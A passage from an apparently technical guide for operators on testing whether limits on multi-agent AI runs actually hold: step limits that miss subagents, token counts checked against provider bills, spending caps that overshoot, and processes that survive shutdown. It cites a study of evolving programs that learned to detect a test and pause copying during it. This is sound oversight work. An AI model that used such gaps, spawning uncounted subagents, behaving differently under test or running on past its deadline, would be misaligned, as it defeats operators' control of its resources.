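Before relying on a limit, an operator can find out what it counts by giving the agents two tasks of 40 lookups each. The lookups in the first task are independent, while each lookup in the second depends on the previous answer, so the agents cannot do them in parallel. The records being looked up should be invented so that the model cannot answer from memory. The table shows how many lookups to expect if each takes one step and the limit allows ten, ignoring the steps used to delegate.

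| Limit with room for ten lookups | Chain of 40 lookups | 40 separate lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock limit | 10 | 40 |
| Wall-clock limit, two agents at once | 10 | 20 |
| Limit on serial depth | 10 | 40 |
| Per-agent limit | 40, by relay | 40 |
| Tree-wide limit on total steps | 10 | 10 |

If an operator has set a tree-wide limit and the agents finish all 40 separate lookups, the counter is missing the subagents.

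A faulty limit would pass the test if the model tends to work alone. The operator should first run the test with a simple script that starts as many subagents as the software allows, and then with the real agents. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the test should not depend on the behavior of whatever the limit restricts. In 2001, Claus Wilke and others studied computer programs that copied themselves and evolved. They tested each new variant separately and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognize the test and stop copying while it lasted, and copying rates in the main population rose anyway.

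### Comparing the count with the bill

The operator's token count should match the provider's. To check this, the operator can give a test run its own account key, so that nothing else appears in the usage records, and have it use subagents and tools, retry a call and cancel a call. Comparing tokens works better than comparing money, because discounts and price changes can hide a missing call. If the provider's total is higher, some calls probably bypassed the counter. If the operator's total is higher, the software may have failed to release tokens that it reserved but didn't use.

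The same run can test whether the cap holds. Khan measured LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that records a call's cost only after the call returns, and blocks further calls once spending has passed the cap. On average, spending exceeded the cap by the cost of the call that crossed it. With 40 agents making calls at once, the excess can reach the cost of 40 calls even when the gateway works as designed, so a larger excess points to another fault.

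The test run should include tools because their descriptions make every request longer. A simplified simulation of Khan's own method used a rough cost estimate that was too low for requests with tools, and spending reached 168% of the cap with one provider and 153% with another. The full version estimated the cost from the entire request and stayed within the cap.

### Checking that nothing runs after the deadline

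For this test, a script can start a subagent, a background program and a scheduled job, each of which sends a message every ten seconds to a log the agents cannot edit. It should also leave a model call in progress and a job waiting on another machine. When the deadline passes, the operator ends the run in the usual way and watches the log. Any message sent after the shutdown comes from something it missed.

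A program can keep running without sending messages, so the operator should also look for remaining processes and rented machines, check the provider's records for later requests, and try each of the run's passwords and keys to confirm that they no longer work. It helps to check again after a day, because a scheduled job may not have started yet and some charges arrive late.

These tests apply to one combination of model, agent software and provider, so the operator should repeat them when any of these changes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Astra from OpenAI's agent software to Anthropic's, 12 of its 44 runs on agent tasks failed their checks because they used subagents. An operator who doesn't want subagents can turn off the tools for starting them, as *SciExam for ENSO* does in one of the agent programs it tests, and then use the script to confirm that the agent can't start them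 another way.
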